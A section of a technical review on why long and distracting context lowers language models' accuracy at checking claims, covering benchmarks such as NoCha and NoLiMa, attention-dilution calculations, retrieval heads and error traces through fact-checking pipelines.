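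Near matches sharply reduced accuracy on an artificial task in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026). Models had to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of about 26,000 random strings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 62% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 43%. Adding eight sequences that were in order except for one swapped pair reduced these scores to 1%, 0% and 2%. When the near matches were next to the correct sequence, the scores rose to 98%, 70% and 64%, so the models could tell the sequences apart when they were close together.

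But this task takes much more work than looking for a date. Models failed mainly because they reached the 16,000-token limit on their reasoning and answer. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4 scored 92% on the version without near matches. Near matches also lowered scores less in word lists taken from real documents, where Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%.

### True and false claims about whole novels

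Novels are a more natural kind of long text, and most of any novel is irrelevant to a claim about one event in it. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) recruited people who had read recent novels to write claims about them. Their dataset, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books averaging 127,000 tokens each. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same event or character, and the two differ as little as possible. Most of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, which makes it harder for a model to answer from memory.

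The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. Claims come in pairs, one true and one false, and the model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both correctly. A model that always gives the same answer would get half the individual claims right but none of the pairs, and random guessing would get 25% of the pairs.

Scoring claims in pairs also removes credit for some verdicts that are right for the wrong reason. In one case, a model rejected a true claim on the grounds that a key had not come from a character's wooden chest. It then correctly rejected the matching false claim, but without disputing that the key came from that chest, so its verdicts clearly did not rest on a consistent account of what happened in the book.

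GPT-4o did best, with 55.8% of pairs correct, and none of the open models beat random guessing. Human readers agreed with the labels on 148 of 152 individual claims, or 97.4%. Karpinska and colleagues report how often each model was right about true claims, false claims and whole pairs. If every wrong answer was the opposite verdict, those counts give the following breakdown.

| Model | Both right | Accepted both claims | Rejected both claims | Both wrong |
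|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 21.7% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 14.3% | 42.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 17.0% | 38.6% | 4.2% |

When these models failed on a pair, they nearly always gave both claims the same verdict, as we would expect if they had missed the detail that separates the two. A model that judged by overall semantic fit should accept both claims, since both resemble the book about equally well. Claude 3 Opus tended to accept both, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo strongly tended to reject both, perhaps because they found no support for either.

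Accuracy was also lower when the claims depended on more of the book. For 121 pairs, annotators recorded how much of the book a reader must read to judge the claims. Six commercial models averaged 59.8% on pairs that depend on one or two sentences, 47.6% on those that depend on a longer passage, and 41.6% on those that require the whole book. The first group is most like the bridge example, but it contains only about 15 pairs.

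To measure the effect of irrelevant text more directly, Karpinska and colleagues gave models the same claims with either the relevant short story, about 21,000 tokens, or the entire collection containing it, about 129,000. They used four such collections. As in the llama experiment, the loss varied widely between models. The pair accuracy of Claude 3 Opus fell by as much as 44.5 points with the full collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two GPT-4 models also lost substantial accuracy, while Google's Gemini 1.5 models changed little.

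### Training on long texts

By early 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview had raised the best NoCha score to 67.4%, according to Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) in *CLIPPER*. They tried to improve much smaller models by training them on claims about novels that are out of copyright. Writing good claims about a whole book is difficult for models too, so they first had models condense each book into a summary and chapter outlines. They then turned these into about 19,000 true and false claims, with reasoning that pointed to the relevant chapters. During training, the small models received the full books.

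On pairs of this kind about books not used in training, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 27.9% to 76.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 51.0% to 73.9%. The gains were much smaller on NoCha, whose claims were written by human readers. Llama rose from 16.5% to 32.2% and Qwen from 24.1% to 32.4%. Training therefore fixed some of the original failures, but the models remained poor at judging NoCha's claims. Pham and colleagues suggest that these claims depend on small details that a chapter outline would leave out. If so, the training may have taught models to check main events better than incidental facts, such as a date in a clause about something else.

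The trained Qwen model accepted 97 false claims and rejected 37 true ones in the part of the test that required linking several chapters. In one of the false claims it accepted, stolen cattle were found with the wrong character. Of the accepted false claims, 43.2% altered an event, 31.6% a person and 6.3% a time. These shares depend on how many claims of each type the test contained, so they do not show that models detect wrong times more easily.

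In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) tested this kind of training on other long documents. They scored claims one at a time using F1, so their results are not comparable with pair accuracy. On claims about financial reports, training on a mixture of artificial and human-written examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 from 0.55 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B started at 0.66 and got slightly worse with every kind of artificial training data they tried on it.

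Their results also show that longer documents do not always mean lower scores. GPT-4o scored 0.81 on the financial reports and 0.71 on sentences from summaries of other documents, although the reports were about ten times as long. The two sets differ in other ways, including the share of claims that are supported, which is half for the financial reports and 92% for the summary sentences.

### The newest long-context scores

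More recent models do very well on some tests with far longer texts. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, the model is given a long conversation containing many requests for essays, poems and other writing, along with the responses. Eight of the requests are alike, and the model has to reproduce the response to one of them. The software developer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on this test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with 512,000 to one million.

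Scores still fell as the text got longer on GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, which gives a model a long list of connections between points in a network and asks it to trace them. Agentpedia, a website that summarises model releases, gives figures from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5, the sister model of Claude Fable 5. On the version that requires following connections outward from a starting point, its F1 score was 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at one million tokens on a simpler version that asks only which points lead directly to a given one. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens" in long tasks, but that is a general description and doesn't measure how well the model checks claims.

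The eight-needle test partly resembles checking a claim against search results, because the model must find the right passage among similar ones. GraphWalks is closer to HOVER, because the answer depends on linking separate pieces of information. A model that loses track of the text will do badly on both tests.

However, the prompts in these tests specify exactly what to find, whereas a claim may be wrong about the detail the model needs to look up. Searching the bridge article for the wrong date, "1987", would find nothing. After finding the real date, the model must still decide whether the difference makes the claim false. Neither test requires that judgement, and neither gives the model a reason to rely on what it learned about the subject in training.

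In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo judged only 40.2% of the NoCha pairs correctly, although an earlier version had scored 100% at 128,000 tokens on the standard needle-in-a-haystack test, which asks a model to retrieve a sentence planted in unrelated text.

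## Why does surrounding text do harm?

GPT-4 Turbo's results suggest that failing to find the decisive fact may be only part of the problem. Irrelevant text could reduce a verifier's accuracy simply because there is so much of it, because parts of it resemble the decisive fact, or because it separates the fact from the claim by a distance that was rare in the model's training data. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, though mostly with question answering, arithmetic and programming tasks.

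### How attention works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, or vector, and revises it in a series of layers. At first, the vector for "1978" in the article on the Aldermoor Bridge reflects only the number. Later it can also reflect that a bridge opened that year, because each layer uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between tokens.

Each layer has many attention heads working side by side. From every token's vector, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, such as the last one before the verdict, the head then does the following:

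1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each token up to that point. This gives each of those tokens a score, which is high when query and key match well. Most models also make the score depend on the distance between the two tokens.
2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of a token with score *s* is e^*s* divided by the sum of the same expression for all the tokens.
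3. It adds up the values of all the tokens, each multiplied by its weight, and passes on the result.

A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much attention weight. But the weights must add up to 1, so every token added to the text reduces the weight of the others.

### Dilution

Suppose that one head has to pick up the year 1978 from a text of *n* tokens. The token for the year scores *d* points more than the others, which all have the same score. Its weight is then

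*w* = e^*d* / (e^*d* + *n* − 1).

The table shows the weight when the lead *d* is 5, and the lead that would keep the weight at 0.60.

| Tokens in the text | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,100 (the bridge article) | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 |

The year makes up most of what the attention head passes on when there are 100 tokens, but less than 2% when there are 10,000, even though the fact and its score are the same.

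Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove a more general version where the irrelevant tokens' scores vary at random. If the decisive token's score leads the others by a fixed amount, its weight approaches zero as the text grows. To keep the weight constant, the lead must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, or by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in length.

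Mohsin and colleagues' proof covers only a lead that doesn't grow enough, so their conclusion that models must lose part of their usable context as a "mathematical necessity" is too strong. A model can increase the lead by learning larger queries and keys. Doubling every score in the example would raise the lead to 10 and the weight at 10,000 tokens from 0.015 to 0.69. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model does this.

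### Distraction

Some irrelevant tokens match the query better than others. An article about another bridge might contain the words "opened in" followed by a different year. Suppose that, in the text of 100 tokens, ten such distractors score 4, the decisive token still scores 5, and the other 89 score 0. The decisive token's weight falls from 0.60 to about 0.19. Each distractor takes as much weight as 55 ordinary tokens, so a few paragraphs on a similar subject could do more harm than many pages on unrelated ones.

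What matters most may be the single best match among the distractors. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, point out that the highest of many random scores tends to rise with their number, even when the average stays the same. They derive an upper limit on accuracy. If the model needs the decisive token to have at least half of the weight, the limit is

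accuracy ≤ *a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*^*N*,

where *a* is the model's accuracy when it misses the fact, *p* is the probability that a given distractor scores lower than the decisive token, and *N* is the number of distractors.

A verifier that guesses between two verdicts when it misses the fact has an *a* of 0.5. If the decisive token scores four standard deviations above the average distractor, *p* is about 0.99997, and the limit is 99.8% with 100 distractors, 86.4% with 10,000 and 52.1% with 100,000. Ghaffari and colleagues include in *N* only distractors with a realistic chance of scoring near the decisive token, so *N* can be small even for a long text.

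Larger scores don't always help. If one distractor among the 100 tokens scored 5.5, the decisive token's weight would be 0.30, and doubling all the scores would lower it to 0.27. A head that concentrates its weight more strongly puts more of it on the wrong token when that token matches best.

To test the idea, Ghaffari and colleagues placed a fact in the text of a novel, along with decoy sentences that gave other values in the same phrasing, and asked GPT-4o for the fact. Accuracy fell as the text got longer. In a second test, which used three models and text of a fixed length, decoys in the same format as the fact lowered accuracy more than the other kinds of distractor.

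A large amount of surrounding text seems to do little harm to some recent models when none of it resembles the evidence. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid two related facts among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts and asked a question that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly at least 98% of the time at every length up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters. These scores should have fallen sharply if dilution worked as it does in the one-head example with a fixed lead.

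*GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning about networks described in long texts, also found no clear effect from the amount of surrounding text. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% with 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. That drop was not statistically significant, but a modest loss remains possible. The type of filler made no consistent difference either, but the types included essays, computer code and Wikipedia text, which differ in style and didn't necessarily resemble the evidence.

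### Retrieval heads

Unlike the one-head example, a real model has many heads in many layers, so a fact that one head misses can still reach the answer through another. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and once they have copied the date into it, later steps can use the copy. Ghaffari and colleagues say that a single head cannot explain every failure.

Heads also specialise, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for those that copy information from the text into the answer. They planted a sentence in unrelated text, asked the model a question about it and tracked each head as the model answered. They counted a head as copying a token if the head gave its greatest weight to that token in the planted sentence and the model then wrote the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of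 the planted sentence's tokens that it copied.

After about 600 such tests, only 3% to 6% of the heads in each model averaged above 0.1, the threshold for what Wu and colleagues call retrieval heads. Between 45% and 73% scored zero. The dilution calculation therefore matters mainly for a small group of heads, which may have much larger leads than an average head.

Wu and colleagues then switched off retrieval heads to see whether the models needed them. Without the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50 on the planted-sentence test. Switching off 50 random heads did much less harm. In a more realistic test using questions about recent news articles, losing retrieval heads lowered Mistral-7B's F1 score by up to 23.1%.

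In some errors, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text, as one would expect with distractors. When a model invented an answer, they instead mostly put their weight on the first token of the input, which contains no information about the question. This doesn't look like the dilution example, in which the lost weight spreads evenly over the irrelevant text.

It isn't clear how far these findings apply to a verifier. Wu and colleagues identify retrieval heads by literal copying, and a verdict of "refuted" copies nothing from the article. But the same heads may well carry the date to the verdict, especially if the verifier quotes the article in its reasoning. Switching them off lowered Mistral-7B's scores when it reasoned step by step, but had little effect when it answered directly, presumably from memory.

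Newer work still focuses on copying. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which tries to improve models' use of long texts by optimising their retrieval heads, uses essentially the same retrieval score. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examines whether a common method of encoding position weakens these heads. In its test, the model must retrieve a random five-character passphrase hidden in the text of a book. The model can't know the passphrase from training, so a correct answer has to come from the text, but the model doesn't have to compare the passphrase with anything.

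### Facts that share no words with the question

Finding a passphrase is also easy because the planted sentence and the question both contain the words "secret passphrase". NoLiMa, a benchmark published in 2025, removes such clues. In one example, the planted sentence states that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. A model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to connect the two.

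The way attention works may explain why this is harder. When the same word occurs in the question and the text, a head can give it a high score by matching the word with itself. Without a shared word, the score depends on a looser association between the city and the building, so the decisive token's lead is probably smaller. In the dilution formula, reducing the lead from 5 to 3 would lower that token's weight to 0.17 in a text of 100 tokens and to 0.002 in one of 10,000. A sentence that mentions Dresden for some other reason might also score higher than the one about the opera house.

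GPT-4o, one of the better models on NoLiMa, fell from 99.3% accuracy on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, ten of the 12 models in the original test scored less than half of what they had on short texts. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues, 2025) tested two Claude models, the newer of which reasoned before answering.

| Model | 250 tokens | 500 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
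|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.2% | 86.2% | 46.0% | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 94.7% | 93.5% | 55.8% | 45.6% |

Both models could usually make the connection in a short text, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain their failures at 32,000 tokens. Pal and colleagues also labelled the text with categories based on the benchmark designers' keywords and defined these categories in the prompt. Even with this help, which a real verifier wouldn't have, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached only 52.4% at 32,000 tokens.

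Results for newer models vary widely. Banerjee and colleagues adapted NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and asked models to cite the lines they had used. In one example, a planted sentence states that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the model is asked who cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. In one version, a second planted sentence supplied the general knowledge needed to link his diet to the dish.

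In that version, Gemini 3 Flash cited the sentence about the character in 99.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 95.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 64.6%, and the open model gpt-oss-120b in 26.1%. A missing citation doesn't prove that a model overlooked the sentence, but gpt-oss-120b also gave the correct answer only 28% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done well at similar lengths with the unrelated facts, so length alone doesn't explain its difficulty here.

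*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports a similar gap between copying a stated fact and drawing an inference from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 copied facts almost perfectly wherever they appeared in the text. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on inferences dropped to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle, but recovered when they were closer to the end.

Claims often share words with the evidence that settles them. The claim about the Aldermoor Bridge shares "bridge" and "opened" with the clause about the ferry company, which should make the date easier to find. The claim "Traffic first crossed Callan's span over the Wenn in 1987" shares neither word with that clause, so it is closer to the question about Dresden. Many claims in HOVER replace a name with a description, which may be part of why HOVER is difficult.

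### Length without distraction

A model can lose accuracy on a long text even when it can find everything it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text into short problems, between the information and the question. The problems were school-level word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming tasks (HumanEval) and a simple test of adding three of 50 listed numbers. The information always came first, where models usually find it most easily.

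Du and colleagues checked that a model could still find the information by asking it to recite the problem word for word, counting any deviation as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the multiple-choice problems perfectly, both in their short form and with 30,000 tokens of essays added. However, its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0% when the essays were added.

This doesn't quite show that the model found the information and then failed to use it, because Du and colleagues tested recitation and problem-solving separately. A model that can recite a passage on request may still neglect it when asked only for an answer. They therefore removed the distraction in stages. First they replaced the essays with blank space. Then they masked the filler, excluding it from the attention calculation so that the model could attend only to the information and the question.

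The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler. In the fourth column, the blank space comes before the information, so the information is right next to the question. The scores without filler varied slightly between experiments.

| Task | No filler | Essays | Blank space | Blank space, information next to question | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 96–97% | 11.0% | 48.0% | 77.0% | 47.0% |
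| Word problems | 86–88% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% | 66.5% |
| Multiple choice | 63% | 39.0% | 43.0% | 43.5% | 41.7% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 9.7% | 25.6% | 39.0% | 7.3% |

The masked filler is the most important case. Masked tokens have no weight, so *n* in the dilution formula is the same as in the short problem. Nor is there any text that the model could mistake for the information. Dilution and distraction by the filler should both have disappeared, yet accuracy on the additions still fell from 97.0% to 47.0%. At least one other cause must be at work. (Du and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B, which fell from 66.0% to 32.0%.)

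But dilution and distraction may still have contributed to the losses with visible text. On the additions, essays did far more harm than blank space, and they contained words that could compete with the numbers. But on word problems and programming, the model did slightly worse with masked filler than with essays. Masking leaves an empty gap of 30,000 positions, unlike any ordinary text, so part of the loss may come from how unusual the test is.

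The results are also noisy. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and accuracy on the additions was lower with 26,250 masked tokens (27%) than with 30,000.

Larger models lost much less in the test with blank space. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every addition right. GPT-4o lost between 1.0 and 7.0 points on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0's score on word problems rose by 6.2 points. Du and colleagues did not test these models with masking, so the strongest evidence that length does harm by itself comes from two open models with seven and eight billion parameters.

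They also found that models recovered much of the lost accuracy when asked to recite the relevant information and then solve the problem from the recitation alone.

### Positions that are rare in training

The masked filler does change the distance between tokens. Most models make attention scores depend on this distance, so a gap of 30,000 tokens can lower a decisive token's score even if there is nothing in the gap. In the dilution example with 100 tokens, reducing the decisive token's lead from 5 to 3 would lower its weight from 0.60 to 0.17, as would adding more than 600 irrelevant tokens.

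Du and colleagues relate their results to an earlier explanation, that training biases models towards certain positions in the text, but they do not test it. Mohsin and colleagues describe how such a bias could arise. Most training texts are short, and even in long ones a model mostly learns to predict the next token from nearby words. In SlimPajama, a large collection of web text, fewer than 20% of the training pairs in a window of 2,048 tokens are separated by more than half the window, and fewer than 5% are near the maximum distance. A model therefore gets little practice at using distant information.

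Changing how a model handles position can improve its accuracy, which gives this explanation some support. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusts the position encoding according to the question. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The adjusted model still lost almost half its accuracy between those two lengths, so either the method only partly corrects the position problem or something else also lowers the score.

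Distance can't explain all of Du and colleagues' results either. When they put the blank space before the information, the information was as close to the question as in the short problem, yet accuracy on the addition problems fell from 97% to 77%. But the model could attend to the blank tokens in this test, so dilution remains a possible cause. The masked test rules out dilution but not distance. The claim that length does harm by itself is therefore true in practice, but it doesn't identify a single mechanism.

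### Which causes apply to claim checking?

The experiment with the llama article is the best evidence from claim checking on why surrounding text does harm. It shows that dilution, at least in its simple form, can't be the only cause. The dilution formula gives the decisive token the same weight wherever it appears, but Qwen3-8B was less accurate when the evidence was a tenth of the way into a text than when it was at the very beginning. Position must therefore affect accuracy, though not necessarily because of a lack of training at long distances.

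The evidence that distraction harms claim checking is weaker, because the experiments that added look-alikes while keeping the necessary information available used questions, word sequences or planted facts rather than claim checking. Verifiers are probably affected too, since an article about another bridge competes with the right one in much the same way. But the effect varied so much between tasks that we can't use those experiments to estimate its size in claim checking.

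The evidence on shared words and masked filler comes entirely from other tasks. NoLiMa and the other tests with planted facts don't require the model to judge a claim. Among Du and colleagues' tasks, adding three of 50 numbers is perhaps the most similar to checking a date, because both involve picking out a few details and doing something simple with them. On that task, Llama-3.1-8B's performance fell more than on any other, while GPT-4o's didn't fall at all, so the result for one verifier may not apply to another.

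Length also matters when applying these findings to Gong and colleagues' explanation. They gave their models only gold evidence, which is usually much shorter than the texts in these experiments. Du and colleagues used at least 3,750 tokens of filler, more than three times the length of the bridge article.

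## Does the model fail to find the fact, to judge it, or to use the evidence at all?

Surrounding text can hide a decisive fact only if the evidence contains that fact. A verifier that wrongly accepts the claim about the Aldermoor Bridge may have received an article that never mentions the opening date. Or it may have received the right article but not used it, relying instead on what it learned in training. A verifier that abstains may have found the date but judged it insufficient to refute the claim. Researchers separate these failures by comparing a verifier's scores under different evidence conditions or by tracing the evidence for each claim through the system.

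### Scores with no evidence, retrieved evidence and gold evidence

One test is to run the same verifier on the same claims with no evidence, retrieved evidence and gold evidence. If the verifier does much better with gold evidence than retrieved evidence, retrieval causes at least some of the errors. Errors that remain with gold evidence must have another cause. If the verifier does almost as well with no evidence, its correct verdicts may not depend on the evidence at all.

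In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran this test with Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media claims about the climate with scientific abstracts. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) ran it on 1,752 health claims with language models and classifiers, which are smaller models that only output a verdict. The scores for the health claims are averages over several models.

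| Verifier and claims | No evidence | Retrieved evidence | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, AVeriTeC (accuracy) | 81.0 | 38.1 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ClimateCheck (accuracy) | 69.1 | 60.0 | 70.9 |
| Language models, health claims (macro-F1) | 33.1 | 34.3 | 64.8 |
| Classifiers, health claims (macro-F1) | 54.7 | 38.6 | 69.2 |

On AVeriTeC, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged 51 of the 63 claims with no evidence, 24 with retrieved evidence and 55 with gold evidence. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a leading model.

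Their search, however, ranked documents by the words they shared with the claim, and its top five results contained only about 13% of the gold evidence on AVeriTeC and 8% on ClimateCheck. The verifier saw only three passages per claim, so in most cases the decisive fact was probably missing. We can therefore infer little from the low score about whether the model can find a fact buried in irrelevant text. The model may often have abstained, which is sensible when the passages don't settle the claim but usually counts as an error.

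The same scores also suggest that withholding the retrieved passages would have helped the model almost as much as replacing them with gold evidence. With gold evidence, the model judged only four more claims correctly on AVeriTeC and one more on ClimateCheck than it did with no evidence, although the samples are too small to measure the difference reliably.

Letting the model request a second search raised its accuracy from 38.1% to 47.6% on AVeriTeC but lowered it from 60.0% to 56.4% on ClimateCheck. The model requested another search for only about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims, even though the first search had usually missed the gold evidence.

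Usmanova and colleagues found that retrieved evidence raised the accuracy of two older Llama models by 6.8 and 21.6 points on AVeriTeC, but lowered it by 19.4 and 24.4 points on ClimateCheck. Informal posts about the weather share few words with scientific abstracts, so a search that matches words is less likely to find the relevant abstracts.

Results for the health claims similarly depend on the source. Deka and Singh searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Where they knew which article a claim came from, the top ten results included it 22.4% of the time. For claims from PubMedQA, a dataset built from PubMed abstracts, the search found the source article 89.5% of the time, and retrieval raised the language models' macro-F1 from 11.8 to 50.2. For claims from PUBHEALTH, which often concern news and public policy, the search found the source 4.8% of the time, and macro-F1 fell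 from 25.7 to 22.4 with retrieval.

A search can also help without finding the annotators' source. On SciFact, a set of claims written by scientists, the search never returned the article the annotators had listed, yet macro-F1 rose from 29.1 to 48.6, so other abstracts must have contained something useful. A low retrieval score therefore doesn't prove that the decisive fact was missing for any particular claim.

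### Tracing the evidence to the verdict

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed the gold evidence for individual claims. They used 100 claims from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a later set whose authors wrote claims to defeat automated systems. For each of the 293 claims they recorded:

1. whether the collection contained the gold evidence
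2. whether the search returned it among its candidates
3. whether the system included it in the passages it passed to the verifier, of which there were at most eight
4. which verdict the verifier gave
5. whether the system's validation rules changed that verdict

The validation rules are automatic checks on the verifier's reply. For example, a verdict of "supported" must come with at least one passage that the verifier marked as supporting the claim. If a reply breaks a rule, the program replaces the verdict with "not enough information".

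In the first experiment, the collections were so small that the evidence was easy to find. There were 46 passages for all the FEVER claims, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten annotated question-and-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. A single search returned the complete gold evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The verifier was Qwen 3.5 with nine billion parameters.

The system still got 62 of those 228 claims wrong. In 56 of these errors, the verifier had the complete gold evidence. Of the other six, four were technical failures and two involved evidence that the system had dropped when it chose the passages.

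More than half of the errors were wrong abstentions. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that annotators had labelled as supported or refuted, and the verifier had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The verifier itself abstained on 15 of these 33. On the other 18, it gave a different verdict, but the validation rules changed that to an abstention.

A verifier that judged by resemblance, comparing only the general sense of the claim and the evidence, should have accepted most of these claims rather than abstained, since the gold evidence was on the right subject. Of the remaining 23 errors made with complete evidence, 12 were on FEVER or FEVER 2.0 claims that received the opposite of the correct verdict. Judging by resemblance could explain those in which the verifier accepted a refuted claim. The other 11 were on AVeriTeC claims, most of which annotators had labelled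 as undecided or as having conflicting evidence.

### Why the system abstained

One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions of workers to the country's prosperity. The search found the gold sentence, which says that the holiday honours those contributions. The verifier marked the sentence as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage was marked as supporting the claim.

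The same thing happened with four other refuted claims. If Pavlíček and colleagues had looked only at the verdict field, the verifier would have seemed to accept all five false claims because they resembled the evidence. But its written reasoning had identified the contradiction each time. Resemblance may still have played a part, since a model's stated reasoning doesn't always determine its answer. In later runs, at least some replies gave the verdict before the reasoning, so the model could have given a verdict based on an initial judgment and corrected it only in the reasoning that followed.

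The most damaging rule applied to claims about what someone had said. Words such as "said" or "declared" triggered a second check on whether the evidence showed who made the statement and when. This check overrode ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. It also ran on a claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", because the rule treated "states" as a verb. On AVeriTeC, the validation rules together lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%.

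When the verifier itself abstained, it often required a more explicit contradiction than the annotators had. For example, it did not treat a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction as sufficient evidence that the film was not horror. This case resembles the disagreement over whether a Colombian singer could also be Canadian, and the verifier's abstention is defensible. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, but the verifier required evidence about the event itself. In four others, it did not take a further step, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. Pavlíček and colleagues used Claude to sort the abstentions by cause, without independent human checks, so these categories are tentative.

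Other models abstained too. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same passages, each abstained on between 17 and 82 of the 215 supported or refuted claims. The Qwen model with 9 billion parameters abstained least often, 17 times, while the versions with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained 37 and 28 times. The rules produced only 85 of the 476 abstentions, and the rest were the models' own verdicts. But the researchers didn't check whether the passages contained the complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been reasonable.

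### The same claims with full collections

The second experiment used the same claims and verifier but much larger collections. For the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, the system searched a copy of Wikipedia divided into 20.8 million two-sentence passages. For AVeriTeC, it searched about 73,000 archived web documents.

| | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% |
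| Accuracy on FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| Accuracy on AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% |
| Wikipedia claims with complete gold evidence delivered | 127 of 128 | 109 of 128 |
| Wikipedia claims labelled supported or refuted, judged correctly | 101 of 128 | 101 of 128 |
| Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", judged correctly | 49 of 65 | 14 of 65 |

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, but for different reasons. On the Wikipedia claims, the search returned complete gold evidence less often, yet the verifier correctly classified as many supported and refuted claims as before. It may have used other passages or its memory.

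Almost all of the loss on Wikipedia came from the 65 claims on which the verifier should have abstained. The small collections contained nothing on the subject of 39 of them, so abstaining was easy. With all of Wikipedia, which has pages on those subjects, the verifier returned "supported" or "refuted" for 48 claims labelled "not enough information". It had been too cautious with complete evidence, but it became too ready to decide when it had related text that, according to the labels, did not settle the claim.

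This is closer to what judging by resemblance would produce, but it isn't strong evidence that the model judges this way. The 48 verdicts include refutations as well as acceptances. Some may also be correct, since FEVER's annotators missed some valid evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues also didn't check what the new verdicts were based on.

On AVeriTeC, by contrast, much of the evidence never reached the verifier. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the 100 claims, but the collections held all the cited pages for only 39 claims, and the system delivered passages from all the cited pages for only six. Even for those six, it may have delivered the wrong part of a page. The full collections also held raw web text, while the small ones held the annotators' own answers, which can state a fact-checker's conclusion outright. The 29-point fall therefore reflects both missing evidence and evidence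 that is harder to use.

### Searching again

If the first search misses the decisive fact, a second one might find it. Pavlíček and colleagues tested several search controllers, which are procedures that let the model choose what to look for next. The simplest has the model read the passages, check whether they are enough and, if not, search for a missing fact. Another has the model write up to three questions and search for the answer to each. A third uses the answer to one question in the next. For example, it finds out who founded a company, then looks up where that person was born. The last is an agent that chooses its own searches.

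With the small collections, the controllers had no more evidence to find. They used two to nine times as many model calls without improving accuracy. The controller that linked questions together lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points, largely because the model often didn't reply in the required format.

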